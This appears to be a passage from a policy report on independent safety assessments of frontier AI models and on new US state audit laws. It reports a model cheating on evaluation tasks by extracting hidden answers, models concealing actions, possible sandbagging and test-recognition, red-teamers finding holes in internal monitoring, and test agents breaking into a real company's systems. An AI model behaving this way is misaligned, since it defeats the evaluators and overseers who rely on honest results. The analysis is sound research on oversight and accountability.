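| Nobody artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities | Party-held | Training records |
| Training put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning | Party-held | Training records |
| The capabilities METR measured fit the trend for the computing power used in training | Party-held | OpenAI's computing figures |
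| OpenAI has no particular reason to think GPT-5's written reasoning is harder to monitor than METR would assume | Party-held, but it depends on an untestable premise | OpenAI's research files would show what it knew; no present method can show that written reasoning is complete |
| No known evidence directly contradicts METR's main results | Party-held | OpenAI's own test results |
| OpenAI has shared any technique or tool known to improve performance drastically | Party-held | Internal tools and interviews with staff |
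| OpenAI does not rely on the model for critical safety or evaluation work | Party-held | Records of internal use |
| The model can't perform security-critical functions without some human oversight | Party-held | Access permissions and logs |
| OpenAI shared confidential information about the assumptions behind the 20-hour limit | Party-held for everyone except METR; the forecast itself is untestable in advance | Publishing the information, and waiting |

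The fourth assurance mentions GPT-5, not the newer model under assessment. That may be a mistake, but a reader can't tell whether OpenAI meant its answer to cover both models.

None of the nine is an unchecked assumption in the strict sense, because METR could not have tested them by sending questions to the model. The unchecked assumptions are elsewhere in the report. To see whether the model was "sandbagging", or underperforming on purpose, METR and an automated monitor looked through 81 transcripts of its reasoning and found no sign of it. Even if those transcripts were a random sample and the reviewers missed nothing, that result would be compatible with sandbagging in up to 3.6 per cent of runs. The monitor had caught only 79 per cent of artificial examples in an earlier test. METR called its sample very limited and said it hoped to analyse the reasoning in all its main runs in future.

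METR had only ten days between getting access to the model on 4 November and sending OpenAI a draft report. It received OpenAI's most important answers on the 10th. On the 12th it learned that a bug might have affected the model, so ideally it would run the tests again.

METR's conclusion depends more on some of OpenAI's assurances than on others. If OpenAI were secretly using the model for safety work, the estimate of 2 hours 40 minutes would still be correct. But if someone had suppressed the model's abilities, almost all of METR's evidence would be misleading, including the model's failure in all ten attempts at two long programming tasks. The written assurances deserve some weight because a false one could embarrass OpenAI if it came to light, but that risk is a much weaker safeguard if nobody is likely to look at the training records.

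### When the model cheats

In June 2026 METR evaluated a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI again gave METR access to the model's raw reasoning, along with updated answers to its questions. This time METR's own measurements failed, because the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended mainly on how METR treated the runs in which the model cheated.

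| Treatment of runs in which the model cheated | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Counting the cheating as success multiplies METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol by about 24. The same choice had raised the estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by only about 40 per cent, which did not affect METR's conclusion about that model. METR did not consider any of the new figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not fully automate AI research, but it relied on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, so its conclusion depended more on the company than it would have if METR's own test had been reliable.

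The cheating also made METR's earlier forecast harder to check. In November, METR had expected OpenAI's models to stay below 20 hours for about six months. That forecast should have been testable by June, but METR could not say with confidence then whether GPT-5.6 Sol was above or below 20 hours.

METR found the model's bad behaviour partly reassuring. OpenAI had noticed and reported incidents in which the model concealed what it had done, so METR thought that OpenAI would probably detect more dangerous tendencies too. METR added that a better-behaved successor might be more worrying, because it might have learned to evade detection. These judgements are consistent, because catching misbehaviour is evidence that the monitoring works, while a fall in detected misbehaviour might mean either that the model has improved or that the monitoring has stopped working.

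To tell these apart, someone has to test the monitoring itself, which METR said was impossible in a traditional pre-release evaluation because it requires deep access to internal systems. An employee of METR and another from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later got that access and spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring. In October 2026 they reported finding a number of new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*. This makes METR's reassurance weaker than it looked at the time, though it does not prove that the monitoring had missed anything serious in June.

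Evaluators also assume that tests are sealed off from the internet, but in July 2026 agents in an OpenAI hacking test broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### When the model knows it is a test

Evaluation awareness is an AI model's recognition that someone is testing it. A model that recognizes a test might behave better during it. In its November 2025 report, METR expected that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could fairly easily identify a METR task, and said it had no great way to rule out deliberate underperformance.

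The same problem was METR's main disagreement with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in March 2026. Anthropic had written a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would commit sabotage, meaning that it would act on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued in part that its tests had found no evidence of dangerous goals. Some of these tests were artificial scenarios, including "honeypots", which give a model a fake opportunity to misbehave. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, METR objected that Anthropic had not analysed in depth how often the model recognised such tests, or how that changed its behaviour.

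A clean test result can be much weaker evidence of safety if dangerous models recognise the tests and behave well during them. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a model has dangerous goals, and that the tests would expose nine in ten such models if the models did not recognise them. If dangerous models never recognised the tests, a clean result would cut the chance to about 0.5 per cent. If they recognised the tests 80 per cent of the time and behaved well whenever they did, the tests would expose only 18 per cent of them, and a clean result would cut the chance only to about 4.1 per cent. If they always recognised the tests and behaved well, a clean result would leave the chance at 5 per cent.

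The 80 per cent figure is invented, and nobody has a reliable one for Opus 4.6. Researchers can't fully test how a model behaves when it is certain that nobody is watching, because they would have to watch it to find out. But they can study how often it mentions being in a test and whether its behaviour changes when a scenario becomes more realistic. METR recommended a deeper investigation of evaluation awareness, so part of Anthropic's assumption could have been checked but had not been. Anthropic also relied on monitoring ordinary use, which helps because a model has less reason to suspect a test there.

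METR also noted some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed, which suggested that more might have gone undetected. Anthropic claimed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from such an assessment, but METR marked its own view of that claim as "Uncertain".

### Agreeing with Anthropic but not with its evidence

Despite this, METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion that the risk of a catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". It wrote that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

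Two months later METR reviewed another Anthropic report, on the risk that Opus 4.6 or a less capable Anthropic model would automate research in some field and thereby cause a catastrophe. METR again agreed that the risk was very low, but it called the report's evidence "inadequate to establish this". With only that evidence, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported that the model could automate research in any important field.

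In both reviews, METR criticized a survey in which Anthropic asked its own staff what the model could do. In March it doubted that a small survey would reliably catch worrying new abilities. In May it added that the questions were too coarse and poorly framed, and that in earlier research it had found it hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one, a small error that matters more in a small sample. METR's broader criticism was that AI could speed up research substantially, and add to the risk, before it automated research completely.

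In both reviews, METR relied partly on what had happened since the model's release. This is decent evidence about abilities, because customers would have had good reason to boast about a model that could do their research. It is weaker evidence about hidden goals, since a model with such goals might behave well for a few weeks, much as the Nimrod flew for years with a dangerous fuel system. Anthropic also didn't have this evidence when it decided to release Opus 4.6. A reader who sees only that METR "agreed" might assume that the company had made an adequate case before release, which is not what METR found.

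As with any assessor who has a reason to be lenient, METR's criticisms are probably more informative than its agreement.

Some of the non-public material that METR saw changed its assessment. METR had a serious concern about whether Anthropic's training rewarded the model for seeking power. It downgraded this to a minor concern after Anthropic privately described a scan of its training tasks and a human check of the 4 per cent that the scan did not cover. Anthropic also disclosed that one of its tests of covert behaviour had methodological problems and probably exaggerated the model's skill. That eased METR's concern about the result but made it slightly more suspicious of the other experiments. Outsiders have to trust METR's account of both exchanges.

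Anthropic removed five passages from the public version of its sabotage report. METR read them, thought removing them was broadly reasonable, and said they had little influence on its conclusions. Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any specific redactions in the report on automated research. But according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, that report relied substantially on evidence Anthropic had not published, including internal tests and monitoring. The number of redactions is therefore a poor guide to how much a reader is missing.

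For each of the two reports, METR reviewed the original and then a revised version, and published both reviews. It recommends reading the review of the original. Publishing both is useful because someone who read only a corrected report would not know which weaknesses an outsider had to point out.

### No fee, but free tokens

METR accepts no payment for its assessments. It says it is funded mainly by donations and refuses any made or directed by employees of leading AI companies. It can afford to refuse them, having raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But AI companies give it access to their models and "significant free tokens", the credits that pay for using a model. METR uses these for research and engineering as well as for the assessments, so losing a company's goodwill could disrupt its other work too.

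The companies' control over what METR publishes has also varied. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR writes that it should not be considered to have "audited" GPT-4 or Claude in its early work, which its list dates to March 2023. It was under a non-disclosure agreement, had no right to tell outsiders what it found, and lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation.

| METR's work | What the company could do | What METR could do |
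|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and Claude, 2023 | Keep all the findings confidential | Advise the company |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025, and GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Review and approve the report, and block conclusions that depended on non-public information | Publish whatever depended only on public information or access |
| *Frontier Risk Report*, May 2026 | Leave without anyone being told, and redact its own non-public information | Publish without the companies' approval |
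| Assessment of Anthropic's research, November 2026 | Redact any non-public information | Disclose that redactions had occurred and whether findings depended on them |

METR had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the company would check the two model reports only for confidential material, and METR says it changed no conclusions as a result. But METR warned readers not to treat either report as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block some of METR's conclusions about risk. OpenAI still had that right in June, a month after METR published the *Frontier Risk Report* on better terms, so the terms did not improve steadily from one project to the next.

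Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The report says that any participant could leave silently until it had approved the use of its non-public information, so readers can't know whether a fifth company joined and left. Silent exit gives companies the same freedom to hide bad news as selective publication does. METR noted redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions.

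METR admitted that its need for good relationships with the companies had affected its judgement about which redactions to contest. It sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. Careful authors often cut such claims, but an assessor who depends on the companies may demand stronger proof for unflattering claims than for flattering ones. METR stood by its conclusions, and it deserves credit for disclosing this, since few readers could have discovered it themselves.

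### An assessment with most of its evidence removed

From August to October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic supplied internal data over about 11 weeks and let METR interview its staff. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* says METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI. METR's staff disagreed about some of this.

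METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) begins with an unusual warning that METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for them. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The redactions resemble a scope limitation in a financial audit, except that the evidence was withheld from readers rather than from the assessor.

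METR added that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, which makes the redactions a bigger problem. When experts can reasonably disagree, as METR's staff did, the conclusion depends more on who read the evidence, and nobody else can read this evidence to interpret it independently. METR's word would have been a fair substitute if the evidence had pointed clearly in one direction, because almost any competent reader would have agreed with it.

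Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might also give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risk METR was worried about. This argument is serious, and it does not apply to most dams. But Anthropic decides which details to redact on these grounds, and it profits from keeping the same details from competitors. A third party could hold the evidence and judge each redaction without publishing anything dangerous.

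METR's access still gave the public information it would not otherwise have had. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. In the private version of the same report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. By this account, the public statement was not false, but it left out Anthropic's uncertainty, and only someone who had read both versions could have noticed the omission.

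### Four levels of assurance

"Independently assessed" can describe almost any of these arrangements. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which rank audits by how little they rely on the company's word. At level 1, an auditor examines a particular system over a limited period. At level 4, auditors continuously verify the company's claims, using methods meant to work even if the company is trying to deceive them.

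METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would be near the bottom of this scale, because METR had two weeks and took nine assurances as true. Such a report would rank higher if the auditor checked the training records behind the first two assurances. Reaching the top would be much harder, because the auditor would also need a way to tell whether the company had shown her all the records.

The scale is useful because it separates the rigour of an audit from its verdict. A favourable level 1 report and a favourable level 4 report may use the same words, but it is much easier to get the level 1 report for an unsafe system. The levels help less with untestable assumptions. An auditor who verified every document at OpenAI still could not show that a model writes down all of its reasoning.

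### Can anyone put a number on confidence?

METR's reviews use verbal grades such as "Agree" and "Mostly agree". One reader might take "very low but not negligible" to mean a risk of one in 100, and another might take it to mean one in 100,000. Giving the risk as a number would expose that difference, and Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 is structured enough for someone to try this.

Anthropic identified eight ways in which the model might contribute to a catastrophe, such as poisoning the training data of its successors, and argued that each added little risk. METR agreed about five and mostly agreed about the other three. If "Agree" means 98 per cent confidence, "Mostly agree" means 90 per cent, and the eight judgements are independent, the chance that all of them are right is 0.98⁵ × 0.9³, or about 66 per cent. At the same confidence levels, the chance could be anywhere from 60 to 90 per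 cent, depending on how the errors are related. A reader who saw eight favourable grades would probably guess higher. But one wrong judgement would mean only that one route was more dangerous than Anthropic thought, and a catastrophe might still be very unlikely.

Anthropic also made some general arguments that work as successive barriers: its training was unlikely to produce dangerous goals, the model was unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the tests, and the model would struggle to do serious harm under the monitoring in place. Suppose these barriers have a 5, 50 and 10 per cent chance of failing, where 50 per cent stands for METR's "Uncertain". If the barriers are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.25 per cent, or one in 400.

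Deceiving the tests and defeating the monitoring may well not be independent. METR's second major objection in March was that Anthropic had very little evidence for an upper limit on the model's abilities. A model more capable than Anthropic believed would be better at both hiding its goals and getting past the monitoring. If a model able to deceive the tests also had a 50 per cent chance of defeating the monitoring, the probability of both would rise to 1.25 per cent, or one in 80.

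All these inputs are guesses, so the result should not decide whether a company releases a model. The exercise is still useful because it shows where more evidence would matter most. Here, better measurement of the model's abilities would strengthen two barriers, whereas another round of artificial tests might add little until someone deals with evaluation awareness.

### Is access worth the loss of independence?

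An assessor can avoid depending on a company by working without its help. METR did this when it evaluated models from two Chinese families, DeepSeek and Qwen, and it lists those evaluations under "no company involvement". It lists its September 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, done before the model's release, as a partnership. Without a partnership, an assessor usually has to wait for the release and can't ask what happened in training or how the developer uses the model internally.

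Closer access has led to criticism as well as reassurance. In March 2026, six months before the Opus 5.5 evaluation, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Someone without that access could hardly have found them legally.

In October 2026 Anthropic went further and gave a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Anthropic wants evaluators to examine this material and publish their reasoned conclusions. It also says evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally.

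METR meets the financial condition better than the operational one. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees now have Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risk but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may publicly question. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the biological and chemical weapons chapter of an Anthropic report, needs approval to publish. NDTV also reports that Anthropic and OpenAI earlier sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, and that both companies choose their own evaluators.

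People who share an office with the staff they assess may adopt the staff's views. The forensic experts whom Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues studied seem to have shifted their scores after far less contact with a client. Nobody has run a similar experiment on AI evaluators, so the size of the effect is unknown. METR's record of published criticism suggests that the effect is not overwhelming, but its admissions about the *Frontier Risk Report* suggest that there is some effect.

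Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in her own name, doubts that better-placed evaluators are enough. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because the science of losing control of AI is immature and companies rarely make claims precise enough to verify. For instance, it is hard to tell whether a company's training has made a model safer or has only taught it to do well on safety tests. Cotra wants the evidence itself to be public, so that safety standards do not have to rest on opaque judgement.

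Her argument is strongest for untestable assumptions. An evaluator inside Anthropic can read the training records to find out whether anyone trained a model to hide its reasoning, but has no special advantage in judging whether a well-behaved model is safe or merely recognises tests. Having many researchers argue over the same published data would help with that judgement. Access is more valuable for party-held assumptions, but only if it covers the right things. METR called GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a low-risk improvement partly on the assumption that the model's architecture, the basic design of its network, had not changed in a dangerous way. NDTV reports that at Anthropic, even the METR team with employee-like access cannot examine model architecture.

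## What legal effect do the new AI laws give to an outside assessment?

On 6 July 2026 the governor of Illinois signed SB 315, the first American state law to require outside audits of the companies that build the most capable AI models. Until now, developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic have decided what an assessor like METR may see. From January 2028 the largest developers will have to give auditors whatever they reasonably need. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), a law firm's guide to SB 315, compares it with similar laws in California and New York, neither of which requires an audit. California legislators considered encouraging certification by protecting certified companies from injury lawsuits, but dropped the idea before their bill became law.

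### What the Illinois auditor checks

SB 315's audit rules apply to developers that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an official text of the bill from before the governor signed it, the developer hires and pays an auditor every year and may rehire the same one. The fee may not depend on the result, neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor must have experience working with experts in the safety of such models.

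These terms leave much of the auditor's dependence in place. She may still hope for next year's contract. The audit provisions do not limit how many years in a row she can be hired, and they require nothing like the random assignment that worked in Gujarat. It is also unclear whether free computing credits like those METR receives would count as a financial interest.

The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. It may require her to read them on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. These restrictions protect real secrets, but without notes or copies, it will be harder for the auditor to defend her conclusions later and for a second expert to check them.

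The audit mainly checks whether the developer complies with the law, not whether its models are safe. Each large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is a risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage. The definition covers only incidents in which the model helps make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

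The developer chooses the thresholds in its own framework. Suppose it promises extra safeguards for any model that scores above 80 on a test of knowledge about biological weapons. The auditor can check the scores and confirm that a model that scored 85 received the safeguards. But if models become dangerous at 60, a developer that releases a model scoring 75 without safeguards has still followed its framework. Auditors of online platforms in the EU have much the same problem when a platform supplies its own benchmarks.

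The auditor has to check compliance with the whole section on frameworks, which also forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Read literally, this duty means she should compare the developer's public safety claims with its internal records. She could then test many assumptions that rest on the developer's word, such as OpenAI's assurance to METR that nobody had suppressed a model's abilities. A cautious auditor might read her task more narrowly.

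Her report must state whether the developer "substantially complied", explain any material deviations, and assess its internal controls. It must also describe her methods, the information she reviewed and any conflicts of interest. The law does not explicitly require her to list what she could not see or what she accepted on the developer's word. A reader might notice that she did not list the training records among the information she reviewed, but would not know whether she had asked for them.

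Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer chooses what to redact, for reasons such as protecting trade secrets or public safety, and must explain the redactions as far as it safely can. It also sends the state a redacted copy. DLA Piper points out that no state body has an explicit right to the full report, whereas an online platform in the EU must send its full audit to the regulator. Illinois officials may therefore have difficulty checking whether the developer has removed something important.

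### Saying what the auditor could not see

A Californian law, AB 1405, comes closer to the financial auditor's duty to disclose a scope limitation. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an entry in a news organisation's database of state legislation, covers audits of the internal controls an AI company needs to comply with state law. The auditor must describe the limitations of her work, including anything within its scope that she did not assess and any "material gaps" in the evidence or access she had. From January 2029, only auditors on a state register may carry out these audits.

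A registered auditor who asks for training records and receives a written assurance instead has to report the gap if the missing records matter to her conclusion. She can still reach a favourable conclusion, whereas a financial auditor with the same gap might have to decline to give an opinion. Certified accountants can meet the reporting rules by following their own profession's standards, provided they cover the same subject matter.

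AB 1405 requires the auditor to give this report to the company, but does not require the company to publish it. Illinois requires publication but, unlike AB 1405, does not explicitly require disclosure of gaps. A developer that used one report for both laws would have to publish the list of gaps, unless it could justify redacting it. Companies that want to keep the gaps private may commission two reports.

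California's rules on auditor independence are more detailed than those in Illinois. An auditor may not review its own work, as BAE Systems did with the Nimrod, or assign anyone to the audit who held a relevant job at the company in the previous 12 months. Reasonable pay for the audit is not in itself a conflict of interest. An earlier draft would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. The final law forbids individuals to seek or accept a job there only while they are taking part in the audit. They could apply the day after they finish, and anyone who expects to do so has a reason to please the company during the audit.

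### The legal protection that California dropped

California passed a second law, SB 813, alongside AB 1405. Its drafts, collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), show that legislators steadily reduced how much a favourable assessment would help a company in court.

In the first version that dealt with AI, the state's Attorney General would have approved private organisations to certify AI models and applications. If a product injured someone or damaged property, the company could have raised as an affirmative defence that its model was certified at the time. An affirmative defence defeats a claim even if the claimant proves everything else, so the company could have escaped liability for a careless mistake, though not for intentional misconduct.

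The bill's supporters argued in its opening findings that reducing the risk of lawsuits would encourage investment, and that legal rewards would draw companies into a "race to the top" on safety. Certification was voluntary, so companies needed a reason to apply. The law firm Pillsbury said a certificate might become a "strategic asset", offering legal protection and a better reputation.

The case against the defence is that it denies victims compensation when the certifier has made a mistake. Suppose companies release 100 AI systems, of which 20 are unsafe. Without the defence, nobody applies for certification, and people injured by the 20 unsafe systems can sue. With it, every company applies to a lenient certifier who clears 60 per cent of unsafe systems, and the companies repair the ones he rejects. That leaves 12 unsafe systems, so fewer people get hurt, but those who do cannot win a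 negligence claim.

A strict certifier who clears 20 per cent of unsafe systems would leave only four, which makes the defence look much more attractive. But companies would have chosen their certifier, and the defence would have made a lenient one more valuable to them. Certifiers would also have written their own standards, subject to the Attorney General's approval of their plans. The Attorney General could have withdrawn a certifier's approval if a product it had certified caused significant harm. That would have given certifiers a reason to be strict about common accidents, but much less reason to worry about a catastrophe that might not happen for decades.

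The next version replaced the defence with a rebuttable presumption. If a company had a certificate, the court would presume that it had taken reasonable care. The injured person could overcome this presumption with "admissible evidence the court finds contrary to the presumption".

It is unclear how much the presumption would have changed. A negligence plaintiff normally has to prove a lack of reasonable care anyway, so a presumption that disappears once she produces some contrary evidence gives the company little extra protection. But if she had to persuade the judge that her evidence outweighed the certificate, she could lose before a jury heard the case. The presumption would have mattered most when the company held the decisive facts, because she would have needed its records to rebut the presumption.

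Legislators also dropped the presumption. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) describes a version dated 5 January 2026, which would have set up a state commission on AI safety and a system of "independent verification organizations" (IVOs). It lists the organisation Fathom as the source of the bill. Legislators later dropped the commission and gave an existing state agency the job of approving IVOs.

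### Relevant, but not conclusive

The final version of SB 813, which became law on 9 September 2026, contains one sentence about lawsuits over harm caused by AI. If an audit followed a standard identified under the law, the fact that someone performed it is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". A company can therefore argue that the jury should hear about its audit, but the jury may still give the audit little weight. The sentence also rules out anything like the conclusive presumption of good faith that protected Boardwalk's general partner.

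The sentence isn't limited to favourable audits, so an injured person could use an audit too. If the auditor warned a company that its safeguards were weak and the company released the model anyway, the warning would be strong evidence of carelessness. This may discourage companies worried about lawsuits from voluntarily commissioning a thorough audit.

The rule is also less demanding than it may look, because its wording changed. Earlier drafts referred to an audit "performed on the system or model", while the final law refers only to "an audit". The final law also defines these audits as examining internal controls, processes or systems, whereas an earlier draft had them examine whether a model met minimum safety requirements. A company might therefore rely on an audit of its procedures even if no outsider had tested the model that caused the harm.

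That audit should be more useful in a negligence case than in a product defect case. Negligence depends on whether the company took reasonable care, and good procedures are direct evidence that it did. They are much weaker evidence that the product wasn't defective, because a careful company can still make a dangerous product.

People may also disagree about which standards apply. Earlier drafts would have required the state to write standards for assessing AI systems. Under the final law, the agency has until January 2028 to draw up criteria for approving IVOs, and it must consider existing standards when it does. The law does not clearly require the agency to select standards for the audits themselves.

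The definition of independence changed as well. Under an earlier draft, an IVO could have no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company it assessed. That could have excluded an IVO that earned much of its income from the company. The final law drops the word "financial" from this test and lets an IVO accept a market-rate fee that does not depend on the result. The law still prohibits financial relationships from affecting the IVO's judgement, but an agency will find it hard to detect when an IVO is lenient to keep a client.

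| Question | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the assessor? | The company, which must have an audit every year | The company, if it wants an assessment | The company, from the state register after 2028 |
| Who pays? | The company, but not according to the result | The company may pay market rates, but not according to the result | The company may pay a reasonable fee |
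| What counts as independent? | Neither side has a financial interest in the other | No operational or management dependence, and freedom from the company's control | No interest likely to impair objectivity, and no review of one's own work |
| Must the assessor disclose gaps? | She must describe what she reviewed, but need not explicitly list gaps | No rule for individual reports | Yes, if they are material |
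| What does a favourable report do in court? | The audit provisions create no defence or presumption | It is relevant but not conclusive | No effect specified |

When California approves an IVO, it does not endorse the AI systems the IVO assesses, and no company has to hire an IVO. The office of Senator McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the framework flexible and says California is acting because the federal government is "unable or unwilling" to assess the risks. But a voluntary audit that offers little legal protection will mostly attract companies that expect to do well in it, and developers with something to hide can avoid it.

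Other legislators are considering similar systems. According to DLA Piper, two members of Congress, one from each party, have released a draft that would have the federal government license and oversee IVOs. Virginia has ordered a study of the idea. Licensing could remove incompetent assessors, but under the federal draft developers would still hire their own assessors from the licensed pool.

### When a safety claim is false

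California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish a framework and disclose their assessments of catastrophic risk. Neither law requires an audit, but developers may use outside assessors. Latham & Watkins calls Illinois's compulsory audit the most significant departure from these two laws.

An outside assessment can still affect a company's legal position under SB 53, because the law makes some false safety claims punishable. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its most capable models, or about how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead people about whether it follows its own framework. Neither rule applies to a statement made in good faith that was reasonable under the circumstances. The Illinois General Assembly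 text contains the same exception and almost the same rules.

This exception works somewhat like a reliance defence. Suppose a developer announces that its model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon, and this turns out to be false. If a competent outsider had tested the model thoroughly and found no danger, the developer would have a good argument that its statement was honest and reasonable. It could not use that argument if its managers knew of an internal test that contradicted the outsider's finding.

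A developer would also have difficulty relying on an assessment that merely repeated what the developer had told the assessor. For example, a company might assure an assessor that it had never trained a model to hide its reasoning, then cite her report of that claim as independent support, although nobody had checked it. Courts could sensibly deny protection in such a case, as American tax regulations do, though neither AI law contains an explicit rule on this.

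When a premise can't be tested, whether a statement about it is reasonable depends largely on how confident the statement is. "Our tests found no sign that the model hides its reasoning" may be true and fair even if the model does hide it, but no present test can establish that "the model does not hide its reasoning." CERN's safety claims changed in much this way, becoming more confident as they passed from scientists to officials. A law against misleading statements gives companies a reason to keep the caveats, but it may also encourage them to say as little as possible.

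The penalties are small. All three states allow up to $1 million for a first violation, and Illinois and New York allow up to $3 million for later ones. A $1 million penalty is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $500 million a year, and the largest developers take in far more. Harm to a company's reputation may well be the stronger deterrent.

People who think a company has misled them also have limited ability to enforce these laws. Wilson Sonsini reports that Illinois and New York expressly bar private suits under their acts. California has no equally explicit bar, but it leaves civil penalties to its Attorney General. Employees there can sue if the company punishes them for whistleblowing. Someone injured by an AI system would probably have to rely on ordinary law, such as negligence, and in California the sentence in SB 813 could affect such a case.

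### Europe's code and the voluntary promises

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks, but not to hire an outside evaluator. The safety chapter of a voluntary code of practice, published in 2025, commits signatories to using qualified, independent outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or they have searched for a suitable evaluator and failed to find one. A signatory that uses no outside evaluator has to justify this to the EU's AI Office, so a missing outside assessment is more informative than it is under SB 813.

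Signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, but only companies that meet official European standards are presumed to comply. This is a safer design than California's abandoned certificate, because the presumption depends on a public standard rather than a favourable opinion from an assessor the company picked. The design's safety still depends on the standard being good enough, which is hard to judge while the science of testing AI is immature.

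The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, as are the pledges by Anthropic and OpenAI to host outside evaluators inside the company, so assessments carried out under them have no special legal status. Anthropic's terms are in some ways stricter than the American statutes. They rule out financial dependence and let METR publicly question redactions, whereas SB 315 lets the developer pay its auditor and gives the auditor no explicit right to challenge redactions. However, the companies choose their evaluators and could withdraw an invitation without breaking any of the audit laws described here.

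A pledge could still have legal consequences if a company misdescribed it. SB 53 forbids misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, so a developer could violate it by saying that embedded evaluators had seen everything relevant to that risk when it had kept them away from an important part of the model's design. A developer that disclosed which parts were off limits would avoid this problem, and readers would know which of the evaluators' assumptions remained unverified.

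## Do the legal rules carry over to AI safety assessments?

Under California's SB 813, the fact that a company had an AI audit is relevant in a lawsuit over harm, but judges can exclude relevant evidence for other reasons. A common one is that the person who made a statement isn't in court to answer questions about it.

Suppose a developer sells an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, to run hospitals' computer networks. Before releasing the agent, the developer hires an assessor, who reports that it is unlikely to do serious harm. Her conclusion holds only if the developer described the agent's training truthfully and the agent did not behave differently because it recognised her tests. The first is a party-held assumption. Nobody can yet check the second, because that would require testing how the agent behaves when it is certain that no one is watching.

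Six months later the agent shuts down a hospital's computers, and a patient is seriously injured. Lawsuits over harm from AI already exist, as Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* (2026) points out, although the best-known ones concern chatbots and suicide.

### The developer offers the report in its defence

The patient sues for negligence in an American federal court, and the developer wants the jury to read the assessor's report. The patient's lawyer objects that it is hearsay. The U.S. Courts' *Federal Rules of Evidence* defines hearsay as a statement made outside the trial that a party offers to prove that its content is true. Judges must exclude it unless an exception applies. A drafters' note in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2013) explains that the value of testimony depends on the witness's perception,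 memory and narration. The patient's lawyer could test all three by questioning the assessor, but can't do so if the developer offers only the report.

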